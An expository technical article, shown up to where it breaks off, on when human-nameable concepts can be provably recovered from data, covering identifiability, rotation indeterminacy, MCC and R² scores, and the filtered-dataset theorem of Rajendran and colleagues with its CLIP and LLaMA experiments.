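# Formal definitions of human concepts and when they can be provably recovered from data

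## What it means to recover a concept from data

In machine learning, a concept is a property that a person could name, such as the colour of an object in a picture, the tense of a verb or the sentiment of a review. Trained neural networks often contain internal variables that closely track such properties, although nobody programmed them in. Several groups of researchers have proposed mathematical definitions of a concept and proved that, under stated conditions, a learner that fits its data will recover the concepts behind the data. The proofs build on older work in statistics on which hidden quantities a dataset can determine.

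Suppose someone trains a network on pictures of toys and finds a variable inside it that rises as the toy gets redder. Another network might have fitted the same pictures just as well with two variables that each respond to a blend of colour and size. If so, the pictures did not guarantee that the network would find colour; the colour variable came from the architecture, the optimiser or the random seed, and the next training run may not have one.

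### Models that no data can tell apart

The usual set-up assumes that each observation x (a picture, a sentence) comes from a list of unobserved numbers z = (z₁, …, z_d), called latent variables, through a function f, so that x = f(z). For the toys, the latent variables might be colour, size, position and lighting, and f turns them into pixels. The function f is called the mixing function, and it is also unknown. A concept is one of the latent variables, or some function of them. The learner receives many values of x and fits its own latent variables and mixing function to these observations.

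Two models are observationally equivalent if they give x the same probability distribution. More data cannot distinguish such models, because every dataset is equally probable under both. A model is identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with a coin. The probability of heads is identifiable, because the frequency of heads approaches it as the number of tosses grows. Suppose the coin is replaced by a program that draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. The settings μ = 1, σ = 1 and μ = 2, σ = 2 both give heads about 84% of the time, so no number of tosses can distinguish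 them.

The ratio is still recoverable, and most theorems about concepts likewise guarantee only partial recovery. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, define identifiability up to an equivalence, meaning that any two models with the same distribution of x must differ only by a change from some stated set. That set is the remaining ambiguity, and its size largely determines how much a recovery theorem tells us. Four kinds of ambiguity come up repeatedly. In the table, c stands for colour and s for size.

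| Remaining ambiguity | What the learner obtains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order and scale | Each true variable times a non-zero constant, in some order | (−3s, 2c) |
| Order and a separate invertible function for each variable | One invertible function of each true variable, in some order | (s³, eᶜ) |
| Invertible linear map | Az + b, with A an invertible matrix | (c + s, c − s) |
| Mixing within a block | An arbitrary invertible function of each group of variables | Hue and brightness scrambled together, size kept apart |

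The rows run only roughly from the strongest recovery to the weakest, because some of them cannot be ranked against each other. Under the definitions in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), recovery can be up to separate functions of each variable or up to a linear map, and neither class contains the other. For example, s³ is a function of one variable but is not linear in the true variables, while c + s is linear but depends on two variables. Block mixing is looser than a linear map within a block and stricter across blocks.

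The type of recovery affects how easily a person can find a concept such as colour in the learned variables. Recovery up to order and scale, or up to separate functions, gives colour its own variable, which a person can look for by comparing pictures. Recovery up to a linear map makes colour a direction in the space of learned variables, and finding that direction takes further information. Recovery up to blocks may leave colour mixed with the other variables in its block in a way that no linear map can undo. When the mixing is nonlinear, independence generally allows recovery up to separate functions at best. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) explains that if two variables are independent, any function of one is also independent of any function of the other, so independence cannot determine the units of either variable.

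There can also be more than one correct choice of "true variables". Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with a temperature, resistance, current and voltage. All four are measurable, but two physical laws relate them, so temperature and current determine the other two. A list of two variables and a list of four are both correct descriptions, and the representation alone does not determine which one a user needs.

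### Two variables and a rotation

The standard failure of identifiability needs only two variables. Let colour z₁ and size z₂ be independent, each with a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and turn the pair by 45 degrees:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each new variable has mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (Var z₂ − Var z₁)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So (w₁, w₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). The joint density also shows this, because it is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation preserves that distance.

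Two different models can produce the same distribution of toy pictures. The first draws a colour z₁ and a size z₂ and renders the picture f(z₁, z₂). The second draws w₁ (roughly, "large and red") and w₂ ("large and not red"), rotates them back by 45 degrees, and then applies f. The mixing functions differ by a rotation, but because the distributions are identical, a learner that fits perfectly may end up with either model. Rotating by any other angle gives another model that fits equally well.

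Factor analysts have known this problem for decades as the indeterminacy of factor rotation. It also affects variational autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress data into latent variables with an assumed distribution and reconstruct the data from them. The assumed distribution is usually this kind of round Gaussian, so the latent variables have the same ambiguity, as Khemakhem and colleagues point out.

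### What the two common scores measure

In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true variables and can score the learned ones against them. To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), one pairs the true and learned variables one to one so that the sum of their absolute correlations is as large as possible, then averages those absolute correlations. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) gives this formula. The other common score, R², is the share of each true variable's variance that a linear regression on all the learned variables explains.

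For the rotated pair, the correlation between z₁ and w₁ is 1/√2, about 0.71, and the other three correlations have the same absolute value, so either pairing gives an MCC of 0.71. But z₁ = (w₁ − w₂)/√2 and z₂ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2, so the regression is exact and R² is 1 for both.

An R² of 1 therefore means that some linear map turns the learned variables into the true ones, but it is not evidence that colour has a variable of its own. Under the right conditions, an MCC of 1 shows that it does, up to order and scale. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses the two scores for these same purposes.

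MCC values below 1 are harder to interpret. A learner that returns z₁³ and z₂³ has separated colour from size completely, but the correlation between a standard Gaussian variable and its cube is 3/√15, or about 0.77, which is only slightly above the 0.71 for the rotated pair. R² falls to 0.6. Correlating ranks instead of values fixes this case, because cubing preserves order. The MCC of a rotation that spreads each variable evenly over all of them also depends on the number of variables, falling from 0.71 with two to 0.5 with four.

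A high MCC can also be misleading. Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on artificial representations whose relation to the true variables they had set themselves. When the true variables were correlated with each other, the MCC of a mixed representation rose to as much as 0.97. For example, suppose z₁ and z₂ are colour and size, and the learned variables are 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂. If colour and size are uncorrelated, the MCC is 0.89. If they correlate at 0.95, it is 0.99 with the same mixing. Joshi and colleagues also derive a chance level. With m learned variables and n samples, pure noise has an MCC of the order of √(2 log m / n), because the matching step selects the learned variable that happens to correlate best with each true variable. For 4,096 learned variables and 100 samples, that is about 0.4. R², which they computed on held-out samples, passed both tests, but it cannot detect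 a rotation.

### What the impossibility results exclude

The rotation depends on the Gaussian distribution. If colour and size are uniform instead, the points (z₁, z₂) fill a square, and rotating them by 45 degrees gives points (w₁, w₂) that fill a diamond. At the diamond's right-hand corner, w₁ is at its largest and w₂ must be near zero, so the two are no longer independent, and a learner that admits only independent variables can reject them. Independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals, is based on this idea. Pierre Comon proved that linearly mixed independent sources can be recovered up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian, a theorem restated in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021).

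The argument fails when the mixing is nonlinear. If we observe people's height and weight, for example, we can replace each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the percentile is independent of height. Darmois published this construction in 1952, as Hyvärinen and colleagues recount. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable, such as a single pixel, can pass for an independent component. Scrambling the observed variables before applying the construction gives endless further candidates. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999), Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and showed how to construct families of them.

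Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) adapted the result to neural networks in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Suppose z has a density and at least two components, all independent. Then infinitely many invertible functions g, from the range of z to itself, preserve the distribution of z while making every component of g(z) depend on every component of z almost everywhere. One such function can be built from the rotation by stretching each component separately until it is Gaussian, rotating, and then undoing the stretching. A learner that receives only x cannot distinguish z from g(z). If each variable it learns tracks a single component of z, then each is a blend of all the components of g(z).

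These theorems apply to methods that receive only independent samples of x and assume only that the latent variables are independent and the mixing function is smooth and invertible. No such method can recover the latent variables for every process that might have produced the data, even with unlimited data. The theorems do not rule out that a particular network, trained on particular pictures, finds colour, because real pictures and real architectures have structure that the assumptions omit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes this reservation and grants that some models may naturally settle on the right solution.

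Locatello and colleagues tested this in an experiment alongside their proof, and the results were discouraging. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six variants of the variational autoencoder meant to separate factors, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds for each combination. The seed and the strength of regularisation seemed to matter more than the choice of method, so whether a model had a variable that tracked colour, for example, seems to have depended a good deal on luck. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. The networks were small and the images artificial or close to it, so the experiment provides little evidence about large models trained since.

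### Three ways out

Positive results add an assumption or a source of information that the impossibility theorems leave out. One such source is a set of environments, which are datasets drawn from the same process under different conditions. Suppose a second batch of toys varies more in colour, so that z₁ has variance 4 and z₂ still has variance 1. In that batch the covariance of the rotated variables is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. Because they are dependent, a learner that requires independence within every batch can discard the rotated variables. According to the review by Hyvärinen and colleagues, Hyvärinen and Morioka extended this idea to nonlinear mixing in 2016. Khemakhem and colleagues later proved stronger results from it. In their model the learner observes, along with each x, an auxiliary variable u, which may be a class label, a time segment or the name of the environment. Given u, the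 n latent variables are independent, and the log-density of each is a fixed term plus a weighted sum of k functions of that variable, with weights that depend on u. (For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, the functions are z and z², so k = 2.) The environments must also differ enough. This diversity condition holds if there are nk + 1 values of u for which subtracting the weights at one value from the weights at each of the others gives the columns of an invertible matrix. For two latent variables with changing means and variances, the condition requires five environments.

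The proof is short when there is no noise. If two models both fit every environment, they give x the same log-density in each one. Subtracting the log-density in a base environment cancels everything that does not depend on u, including the term for how the mixing function stretches space. This leaves a weighted sum of the k functions of each latent variable, plus a constant, and the sums from the two models must be equal. With nk such equations and an invertible matrix of weights, one can solve for the functions and find that one model's functions are a linear map of the other's. When k is at least 2 and the mixing function is smooth enough, Khemakhem and colleagues show that this map matches each latent variable in one model with a single variable in the other, so the variables are recovered up to their order and a separate function applied to each. If the latent variables are Gaussian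 and only their means change, the linear ambiguity remains, because a rotated pair with shifted means is still an independent pair.

In their simulations, with five latent variables and 40 segments of 1,000 samples, the method reached an MCC above 0.95, while three autoencoders without u failed to separate the sources. They later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim that the theorem covers discrete observations, so the theorem does not apply directly to text as a string of words. The number of environments it requires grows with the number of latent variables, but Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Interpretable Concepts* that a chosen set of concepts can be recovered from fewer.

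Restricting the mixing function can also make the latent variables recoverable. The oldest such restriction is linearity. A more recent one is sparsity, the assumption that each latent variable influences only some of the observed ones. If colour affects one group of measurements and size affects another, then the rotated variables w₁ and w₂ each affect both groups, so describing the data with them requires more connections than using colour and size. A learner that minimises the number of connections can then rule out the rotation. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) proves recovery up to order and a separate invertible function for each variable, using assumptions on the mixing process alone and no auxiliary variable. The sparsity assumption is hard to check on real pictures because nobody observes the mixing function.

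The most direct remedy is to label the data. If someone has written down the colour of every toy, the problem becomes ordinary supervised learning, and with unlimited labelled data even a simple method such as nearest neighbours will predict colour as well as the pictures allow. Labels also establish which variable is colour, whereas after recovery by environments or by sparsity someone still has to match names to variables. But labels cover only the concepts an annotator thought of. They also do not ensure that the network uses colour to predict the label. If every red toy in the training set is also large, a network that detects size does equally well.

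### Reading and changing a trained network

Much research on concepts starts from an already trained network. The network's representation of an input is the vector of numbers it computes from that input, usually at one chosen layer. This representation takes the place of the learned variables in the theory above, but it may have thousands of entries, and training may not have made them independent.

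A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a labelled concept from the representation. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the concept can be read linearly from the representation. This is the same sort of evidence as a high R², and a probe trained on a rotated version of the representation would be just as accurate.

Steering alters a model's representation along a chosen direction while the model runs, in order to change its output. It tests whether the direction affects the output, which a probe cannot do. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points to cases where a probe detects a concept accurately but steering along the same direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour.

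A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each vector stands for one concept. It needs no labels, but without further assumptions, more than one dictionary may give a good reconstruction from few vectors. One of the method's assumptions, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), is that it finds the model's true basis rather than an arbitrary rotation of it.

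### Unlimited data and perfect fitting

Identifiability describes an ideal learner. *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists the requirements for the method of Khemakhem and colleagues: a model flexible enough to represent any function, an approximation to the latent variables' distribution that can match the true one, infinite data, and an optimiser that reaches the global optimum. No real training run meets all of these requirements. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) addresses the separate question of how quickly errors shrink as the sample grows, in the setting with auxiliary variables. A network can thus miss a concept because its data violate a theorem's conditions, or because the conditions hold but training falls short of the optimum. The negative results apply even to an ideal learner. If two models fit equally well in the ideal case, no amount of data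 can distinguish them, and any preference must be based on something other than the data.

The proposals in the following sections define concepts in different ways, some as properties of the process that generates the data and some as directions inside a network. We can compare them by how they define a concept, what the data must be like for a learner to recover it, and what remains undetermined after recovery.

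## Concepts as linear functions of hidden variables

In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) aim to recover only a few chosen concepts, because recovering every latent variable behind a collection of pictures takes many environments and most of those variables may not be of interest. They define a concept as a linear function of the latent variables and prove that n + 2 datasets typically suffice to recover n one-dimensional concepts, however many latent variables there are. With 1,000 latent variables and five concepts of interest, that means seven datasets, while they say methods that recover the whole model would need at least 1,000.

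### Concepts, valuations and atoms

As before, each observation is x = f(z), where z is now a list of d latent variables. The mixing function f must be differentiable and injective, meaning that different values of z always give different pictures, so each picture x has exactly one latent vector, f⁻¹(x). There are no other restrictions on f. Rajendran and colleagues assume only that some representation exists in which the concepts are linear, and do not claim that z is the true process behind the data.

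A concept is a linear map A that turns the d latent variables into a shorter list of numbers. A valuation b is one possible value of that list. A picture x satisfies the concept with valuation b if A f⁻¹(x) = b.

An atom is a concept whose output is a single number. A vector a defines it, and its value in a picture with latent variables z is the inner product ⟨a, z⟩ = a₁z₁ + … + a_d z_d. An atom can therefore be any weighted sum of the latent variables, including just one of them. If redness is an atom, the pictures with redness 2 form a flat slice of latent space with one dimension fewer than the whole, and those with redness 3 form a parallel slice. "Small dark red toys" is a two-dimensional concept with one row for redness, at a high valuation, and one for size, at a low valuation.

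### Datasets made by a noisy filter

The learner receives one base dataset and m filtered datasets. The base distribution p can be almost any distribution with a density, so colour and size may be correlated, unlike in independent component analysis.

To make a filtered dataset, a collector goes through the base pictures, estimates the redness of each, and keeps those whose estimate equals some target b. The estimate is ⟨a, z⟩ + ε, where the error ε does not depend on z and has a symmetric density q. By Bayes' theorem, the latent vectors of the pictures that the collector keeps have the density

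p_C(z) ∝ p(z) · q(b − ⟨a, z⟩)

This is the concept conditional distribution. For a concept with several atoms, the formula has one factor q for each atom, so the collector's errors on colour and size must be independent. Rajendran and colleagues include the noise because collectors make mistakes, and because conditioning on an exact value, which has probability zero, is mathematically delicate.

The collector selects pictures without changing them. Much earlier work on recovering latent variables relies on interventions, in which an experimenter forces a latent variable to take a new value. Selected data are usually easier to obtain. For example, hospitals admit patients according to the severity of their condition, and pictures can be sorted by content using their captions. Some properties, such as psychological traits, cannot be manipulated at all.

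### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has five assumptions.

- The mixing function is injective and differentiable.
- There are n linearly independent atoms. Each filtered dataset selects on some subset of them, and each atom appears in at least one filter.
- The filter noise is Gaussian, with mean zero and the same variance σ² throughout.
- The valuations are diverse enough. Let M be a matrix with a row for each filtered dataset and a column for each atom, containing 1/σ² where the dataset filters on the atom and 0 elsewhere. Let B be the same matrix with each 1/σ² multiplied by the valuation used. M must have rank n, and there must be a row of weights v, one for each dataset, such that vM = 0 and every entry of vB is non-zero.
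- For every pair of atoms, some dataset filters on the first without the second, and some other dataset does the reverse. No method can separate two concepts that always occur together.

Under these assumptions, any two models that fit all the datasets agree on the value of every atom in every picture, up to order, scale and shift. If one model gives an atom the value t, the other gives it λ(t + k), where λ is non-zero and both λ and k are the same for all pictures. The learner doesn't need to know which atoms each collector used or how many atoms there are.

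This remaining ambiguity is a matter of convention. The filter does not change if we double a, b and σ together, reverse the signs of a and b, or move the origin of latent space and adjust the valuations to match. The theorem does not determine f in the directions on which no dataset filters. It also does not determine the angles between atoms, because an invertible linear map of latent space can change those angles without changing any atom's value.

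### The core of the proof

The proof compares how common a picture is in a filtered dataset with how common it is in the base dataset. The logarithm of this ratio is the log-odds. As in the proof of Khemakhem and colleagues, the terms that the two datasets share cancel. For a single atom with value t and Gaussian noise,

ln p_C − ln p = −(t − b)²/(2σ²) + constant = −t²/(2σ²) + bt/σ² + constant

The log-odds are therefore quadratic in the atom's value. With several atoms, dataset e has the log-odds

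∑ᵢ (−½ Mₑᵢ tᵢ² + Bₑᵢ tᵢ) + constant

If we multiply each dataset's log-odds by its weight in v and add the results, the squared terms cancel because vM = 0. This leaves a linear function of the atoms' values, with the entries of vB as its coefficients.

Take two atoms, redness r and size s, with σ² = 1. The colour dataset filters on redness at valuation 2, the size dataset filters on size at valuation 1, and the joint dataset filters on both, with redness at 0 and size at 3. The rows of M are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so v = (1, 1, −1) gives vM = 0. The rows of B are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3), so vB = (2, −2), and both entries are non-zero. Measuring each dataset's log-odds from their maximum removes the constants:

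L_colour = −½(r − 2)²

L_size = −½(s − 1)²

L_joint = −½r² − ½(s − 3)²

L_colour + L_size − L_joint = 2r − 2s + 2

A picture with r = 1 and s = 2 has an L_colour of −½, so its redness is one unit from 2, either 1 or 3. Its L_size is also −½, so its size is 0 or 2. Its L_joint is −1, so the combination equals −½ − ½ + 1 = 0. Of the four candidate pairs, only r = 1 and s = 2 agrees with this value.

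| Candidate (r, s) | 2r − 2s + 2 |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 4 |
| (3, 2) | 4 |
| (3, 0) | 8 |

The same comparison works for almost every picture. Ties occur only along a few lines in the plane of r and s, and those cases follow by continuity.

Now suppose the joint dataset uses the same valuations as the other two, with redness at 2 and size at 1. Then L_joint equals L_colour + L_size, so the joint dataset adds no information, vB is (0, 0), and the combination is 0 for all four candidates. If only the redness valuation differs, the combination contains r but not s, so it cannot distinguish the two sizes. This is why the theorem's condition requires the joint dataset to give each atom a different valuation from the one used in the other datasets.

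The atoms can be recovered even without this condition. The colour dataset alone determines the distance |r − 2| for every picture. A differentiable function with this absolute value must be either r − 2 everywhere or 2 − r everywhere, because switching between them at r = 2 would create a kink. The theorem allows a change of sign, so the colour and size datasets, together with the base, determine both atoms. Rajendran and colleagues remark that equal valuations in all environments would prevent identifiability, but this is too strong for this example. In practice, recovering r this way is fragile because it requires taking a square root of the log-odds near their peak, where small errors in the log-odds become large errors in r.

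The example also took M and the valuations as known. To find M, the learner looks for the pictures where a dataset's log-odds are highest. For the colour dataset, these are the pictures with r = 2, which form a set with one dimension fewer than the set of all pictures. For the joint dataset, the peak has two dimensions fewer. Doing the same for sums of log-odds gives the number of different atoms each group of datasets uses, and these counts determine M up to the naming of the atoms. To find the valuations of one atom, the learner holds the other atoms fixed, which the last assumption in the list makes possible, and measures how far apart the datasets' peaks lie along the remaining direction. This argument uses log-odds at the peaks, so the base data must cover them, but a peak may lie at a combination of values that real pictures rarely show.

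### Counting the datasets

The condition on v requires at least n + 1 filtered datasets, so with the base there are at least n + 2 datasets, or four in the example. One filtered dataset for each atom and one that filters on all the atoms are enough, provided the valuations differ.

The method of Khemakhem and colleagues also applies here, but it needs 2n + 1 datasets because it treats each atom's value and its square as separate unknowns. Two atoms require five datasets, and five atoms require 11, compared with seven under the new theorem. Rajendran and colleagues need fewer because they use the fact that a value determines its square. They expect that n + 1 might be enough under suitable assumptions, and the smoothness argument above shows one case where it is. An advantage of the older method is that it allows the filter noise to vary between datasets. The new proof lets the noise differ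 between atoms, but each atom must have the same noise in every dataset that filters on it.

The saving also depends on collectors filtering on several atoms at once. If each dataset filters on only one atom, the squared redness terms cancel only if the weights of the redness datasets sum to zero. A linear term in redness then remains only if at least two of those datasets use different valuations. Each atom therefore needs two datasets, and the total is again 2n + 1.

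### Three experiments

Rajendran and colleagues ran one experiment on synthetic data, where the true atoms are known. They drew the latent variables from a mixture of three Gaussians, passed them through either a linear map or a small neural network, and produced n + 1 filtered datasets, with 5,000 samples per environment. To recover the atoms, they trained a network, whose last layer has the quadratic form of the log-odds, to distinguish each filtered dataset from the base. Across settings with two to four atoms and three to eight latent variables, R² ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 and the MCC from 0.86 to 0.98. The conference version adds results for larger latent spaces. The table gives averages over five seeds for nonlinear mixing.

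| Atoms | Latent variables | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

With three atoms and linear mixing, R² was 0.99 but the MCC was only 0.86, so the learned variables still mixed the atoms to some degree. The number of datasets in the theorem does not depend on the number of latent variables, but the scores were clearly lower with 25 latent variables and varied a good deal between seeds.

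Of the three experiments, only this one tests recovery from filtered data, and it does not match the theorem exactly. The last layer used information about which concepts each dataset was filtered on, and the theorem does not require that information. The appendix also describes the filtered concepts as atomic. If every dataset was filtered on a single atom, n + 1 datasets cannot satisfy the condition on v. The good scores would then be evidence that recovery works somewhat beyond the theorem's assumptions, as the smoothness argument suggests.

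The second experiment uses CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with their captions. A caption acts as a rough filter on images, so "a dog" selects on one concept and "a red flower" on two. Rajendran and colleagues took two trained CLIP models with different architectures and gave them images of simple three-dimensional scenes with six known factors. For each factor, they fitted linear classifiers between pairs of values, averaged the resulting directions, and measured where held-out images fell along the average direction. Shape, scale and orientation corresponded well to parallel slices of the representation. The three hues corresponded less clearly, which the researchers attribute to colour needing at least two numbers to describe.

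If both models had recovered the same atoms, their measurements would agree up to scale and shift, with a correlation of 1 or −1. The correlation was 0.95 for shape, between 0.83 and 0.86 for the hues, −0.70 for orientation and 0.53 for scale. The orientation measurement followed the absolute value of the angle, so scenes turned left and right by the same amount received similar values, and the direction did not capture the factor that the labels described. The experiment supports the idea that trained networks represent some concepts linearly, and it partly confirms that different models agree. But the directions came from labels, and Rajendran and colleagues say that their theory does not explain how CLIP behaves, because CLIP's training objective differs from theirs.

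The third experiment concerns truthfulness in LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. It builds on Inference-Time Intervention, a steering method that averages the differences between the model's representations of true and false answers to the same questions, then adds this average to the model's representations as it runs. Rajendran and colleagues offer an explanation for why this works. If truthfulness is linear in the representation, false answers lie near one slice and true answers near another. Each difference between a true and a false answer then includes the shift between slices, plus incidental changes that tend to cancel in the average. They propose giving more weight to pairs whose question resembles the current one, and call the method steering matrices because a single matrix can do this calculation.

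On the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the unmodified model scored 25.7%, the best earlier method 28.8%, and steering matrices 29.5%. The reported spread over three seeds was 2 percentage points for steering matrices and 0.4 for the earlier method, so the gain of 0.7 points could easily be noise. Steering matrices also changed the model's next-word probabilities more, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.41 against 0.27 for the earlier method.

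This last experiment assumes the theorem's conclusion, namely that the language model has learned the latent variables up to a linear map and that truthfulness is linear in them. The theorem also would not determine how to steer the model, even if its assumptions held. An atom lets us read a concept from the representation, but many vectors lead from the "false" slice to the "true" one, and they differ in what else they change. Which of them is shortest depends on angles, which recovery leaves undetermined, as the conference version acknowledges. One can look for a vector that leaves the other recovered atoms unchanged, but it may still change concepts that are not among them.

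### How much work the word "linear" does

Since f is almost arbitrary, requiring concepts to be linear excludes very little. Suppose the concept of interest is r + s², a curved function of redness r and size s. We can replace the latent variables (r, s) with (r + s², s) and build the inverse change into f. The pictures stay the same, but the curved function is now a latent variable and therefore linear. The same change of variables works for any set of smooth functions that can serve together as coordinates. It fails for concepts that determine one another, since r, s and their product rs cannot all be linear in the same representation. The theorem's atoms are linearly independent, so such a set never arises.

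The filter determines whether the learner returns r or r + s². The log-odds depend only on the quantity the collector selects on, so the concept is whatever the collector responded to. If the person sorting the toys favors bright ones when asked for red ones, the learner will recover the blend of redness and brightness that this person used.

The Gaussian assumption then determines the units. Suppose a collector judges redness on a logarithmic scale, as people do for some sensations, and makes Gaussian errors on that scale. The log-odds are then quadratic in log r, and the learner returns log r, so a step in redness from 1 to 2 counts the same as a step from 4 to 8. If the collector's errors instead had the same size at every level of redness, the learner would return r itself. If the noise had an unknown shape with a single peak, the log-odds would still show which pictures are equally far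 from the target, but they would not measure the distance between slices.

Rajendran and colleagues call Gaussian noise a conventional choice and expect similar results for other families, with changes to the proof. They also list other ways to define a filtered dataset. For instance, a collector might fill quotas so that redness has a fixed distribution around the target, whatever its distribution in the base. The log-odds would then include the logarithm of how common each level of redness is in the base, and would no longer be quadratic in general. Under another definition, which resembles an intervention, the log-odds would also depend on how redness relates to the other latent variables. The cancellation of squares thus depends on how the data are collected, and the researchers regard the definition that produces it as the closest to practice. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent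 Concepts* (2025) objects more generally that earlier guarantees for concepts rest on specific parametric assumptions.

Rajendran and colleagues base their case for linearity on many studies finding that trained networks represent properties such as sentiment along straight directions, a pattern known as the linear representation hypothesis. They also doubt that people's concepts coincide with the true generating variables, because a natural image may have a huge number of these and people keep inventing new concepts, such as the mobile phone in the last hundred years. Defining concepts as linear functions of the variables lets the user choose a few concepts and avoid having to recover every variable.

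This is a good reason to look for linear concepts in a particular trained network. There the representation is fixed, so nobody can choose the coordinates to make a concept linear, and an experiment can show that it isn't, as the CLIP experiment could have done. The theorem, however, lets the learner choose f freely, and its conclusion then depends almost entirely on the assumptions about the filter.

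### How many samples

The theorem assumes that the learner knows each dataset's distribution exactly. Two later works give error bounds for finite samples, though in different settings. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) starts after the recovery step, with variables that another method has separated, and uses a small number of labels to match them to named concepts. Its linear estimator has a finite-sample guarantee, but the guarantee for its more flexible kernel-based version holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

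*Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) bounds the error in estimating a single concept direction inside a trained network that controls robots from images and instructions. For each concept, the method collects inputs that activate it while suppressing the others, and takes the direction in which their representations vary most. If d is now the dimension of the representation and n the number of inputs for the concept, the sine of the angle between the estimated and true directions is at most of the order of √(log d / n). The bound halves when the number of inputs quadruples, and grows by a factor of about 1.4 when the dimension is squared.

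The paper only sketches the proof, which treats the covariance of the representations as one strong direction plus noise. This works if the noise has the same variance in every direction. Otherwise, the direction of greatest variance generally tilts away from the concept, and more data will not correct the tilt. Assuming that every other concept is suppressed is also much stronger than assuming a noisy filter on one concept. Neither work shows how many pictures the theorem of Rajendran and colleagues would need.

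### A subspace without axes

A result on language models shows how much of the recovery depends on having filters for individual concepts. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified version in which each task is a linear rule y = ⟨w, x⟩. The inputs x have many dimensions, but the vectors w all lie in a small subspace, so w = Uβ, where the r columns of U span the subspace and β lists the task's r coefficients. If toys have hundreds of measurable properties but every task sets a price from redness and size alone, then r = 2.

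The subspace can be recovered from the average of xy over each task's examples. This average equals Λw, where Λ is the covariance of the inputs, so if Λ is known, multiplying the average by Λ⁻¹ gives w. When r tasks have linearly independent coefficients, their vectors w span the subspace. The average has to be computed separately for each task, because the average of xy over all tasks is zero when the coefficients are centred on zero.

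But the individual concepts remain undetermined, because the model has the same rotation problem as factor analysis. Rotating the axes for redness and size, along with each task's coefficients, changes neither w for any task nor the distribution of the coefficients, which is a round Gaussian. Filtered datasets avoid this ambiguity because a collector who selects on redness alone singles out one direction.

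Tang and colleagues also show that, with M examples, the error in the estimated coefficients is at most of the order of √(r + log(1/δ)) / M, with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound depends on the size of the subspace, r, and not on the number of input dimensions. It assumes noiseless labels; label noise would add a term that shrinks more slowly, in proportion to √(r/M). Irrelevant input dimensions add a separate error that grows with their variance. These bounds apply to learning a new task within the subspace. The result about recovering the subspace itself assumes exact averages.

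They then looked for a similar structure in the language model Llama-3-8B. They gave it prompts with examples of a factual relation, corrupted some of the prompts so that the examples no longer agreed, and copied part of the model's internal representation from the intact run into the corrupted one. Copying a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying everything outside it restored none. Random subspaces of the same size had little effect, and inserting the subspace content from a different relation shifted the model's answers towards that relation. So information about the task is concentrated in a small part of the representation, at least for these prompts. However, Tang and colleagues' concepts are not properties with human names. Someone would still have to divide those 70 or so dimensions to say which direction stands for which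 relation, and the recovery result does not show how.

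## Concepts as hidden variables that differ between classes

The theorem of Rajendran and colleagues depends on how a collector's errors are distributed. Zheng, Xie and Zhang, in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, rely instead on which classes have which concepts. In one of their examples, a child who sees sharks and turtles can learn what a shell is because turtles have one and sharks don't. They prove that a learner can separate concepts by such comparisons if the classes differ in the right pattern. They assume no particular form for any distribution, and the concepts need not be linear.

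### Classes, concepts and the matrix between them

A concept is now a single latent variable. Observations still come from x = f(z), and the learner also sees which class or classes each one belongs to. A concept is class-dependent if its distribution changes with the class, and class-independent otherwise. When the classes are sharks and turtles, for example, "predator", "sleek body", "ocean" and "shell" are class-dependent, while lighting and water temperature are class-independent.

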